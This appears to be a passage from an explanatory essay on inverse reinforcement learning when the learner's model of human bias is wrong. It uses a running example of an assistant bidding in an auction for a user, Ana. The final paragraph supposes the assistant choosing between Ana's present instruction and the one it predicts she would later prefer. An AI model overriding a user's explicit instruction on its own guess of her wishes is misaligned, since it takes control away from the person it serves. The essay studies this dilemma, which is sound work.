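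Their main result is more hopeful. If θ stands for the numbers that describe a reward function, then under certain conditions

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person,

where c is a positive constant that depends on how people's choices respond to rewards. Improving the model then lowers the limit on the error in the reward. Roughly speaking, the conditions require that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it. If you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, better chocolate shouldn't make you switch. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the conditions, but in their simulations and in data from people playing a computer game, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

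Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to this way of measuring error. Two reward functions can assign almost the same numbers and still rank two bids in opposite orders, as when one scores 25 above 40 by 0.01 and the other scores 40 above 25 by 0.01. Doubling every score, by contrast, can change the numbers a great deal without changing which bid ranks highest. They therefore compare reward functions by how they rank courses of action. They conclude that, on this measure, even a very mild error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

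Their measure is better for Ana's assistant because the assistant has to act on the ranking. But the worst cases may be rare, so we can't infer from their result how often ordinary biases would mislead a learner this badly.

The hopeful result is also hard to apply to Ana. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by comparing what the person does with what the model predicts for someone with the person's true reward. A designer who doesn't know what Ana values can't make that comparison. Predicting her bids accurately doesn't show that the model has her values right, since the greedy reading predicts them perfectly and still gets her values wrong.

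### Staying uncertain and asking again

An engineer might reply that the learner can consider several models of Ana, ask her questions when those models conflict, and avoid drastic actions in the meantime. The mushroom experiment supports this, since the learner that allowed for uncertainty about how far ahead its guides were planning did best at new patches.

Being uncertain helps only if the learner's hypotheses include the right one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider giving a learner a long list of known biases, but point out that psychologists may have missed some important ones. If anchoring isn't on the list, the learner may become more and more confident in a wrong explanation of Ana's bids. A learner that discovered biases for itself wouldn't need a list, but they note that it would need some limits on the errors people can make, or it could conclude that people act against their own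 interests. They suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, which is more realistic than assuming noisy rationality but is still a normative assumption.

A learner that asks Ana questions also has to assume something about how she answers them. Jeon and colleagues have the robot ask for whichever kind of feedback it expects to learn most from, which it calculates with the same formula and the same β. Suppose a learner is 90 percent sure that β for Ana's remarks is 2, gives the other 10 percent to −2, and has no opinion about which bid was better. If she says "25", it becomes about 80 percent sure that 25 was better. After three such answers it is almost 90 percent sure, but further agreement can never take it past 90, because the answers don't change the probabilities it gives to 2 and −2.

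The assistant could accept that limit and leave the decision to Ana. It could show her both figures, bid what she chooses and stop whenever she tells it to. It would then only need to assume that following her instructions usually serves her better than ignoring them. This weak assumption excludes a reading that reverses everything she wants, under which "stop" would be a reason to carry on, and few people would object to that. The assistant wouldn't need an exact value of β or a complete theory of her biases.

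Leaving the decision to Ana works less well for this mistake. If the assistant asks her while the machine is showing a high number, she may well tell it to bid 40, but the next morning she may say 25. The assistant has a reason to wait for the morning answer only if it assumes that she judges better when she hasn't just seen a number. If the auction closes tonight, the assistant can't wait, and it has to decide whether to follow the instruction she gives now or the one it expects her to wish she had given.
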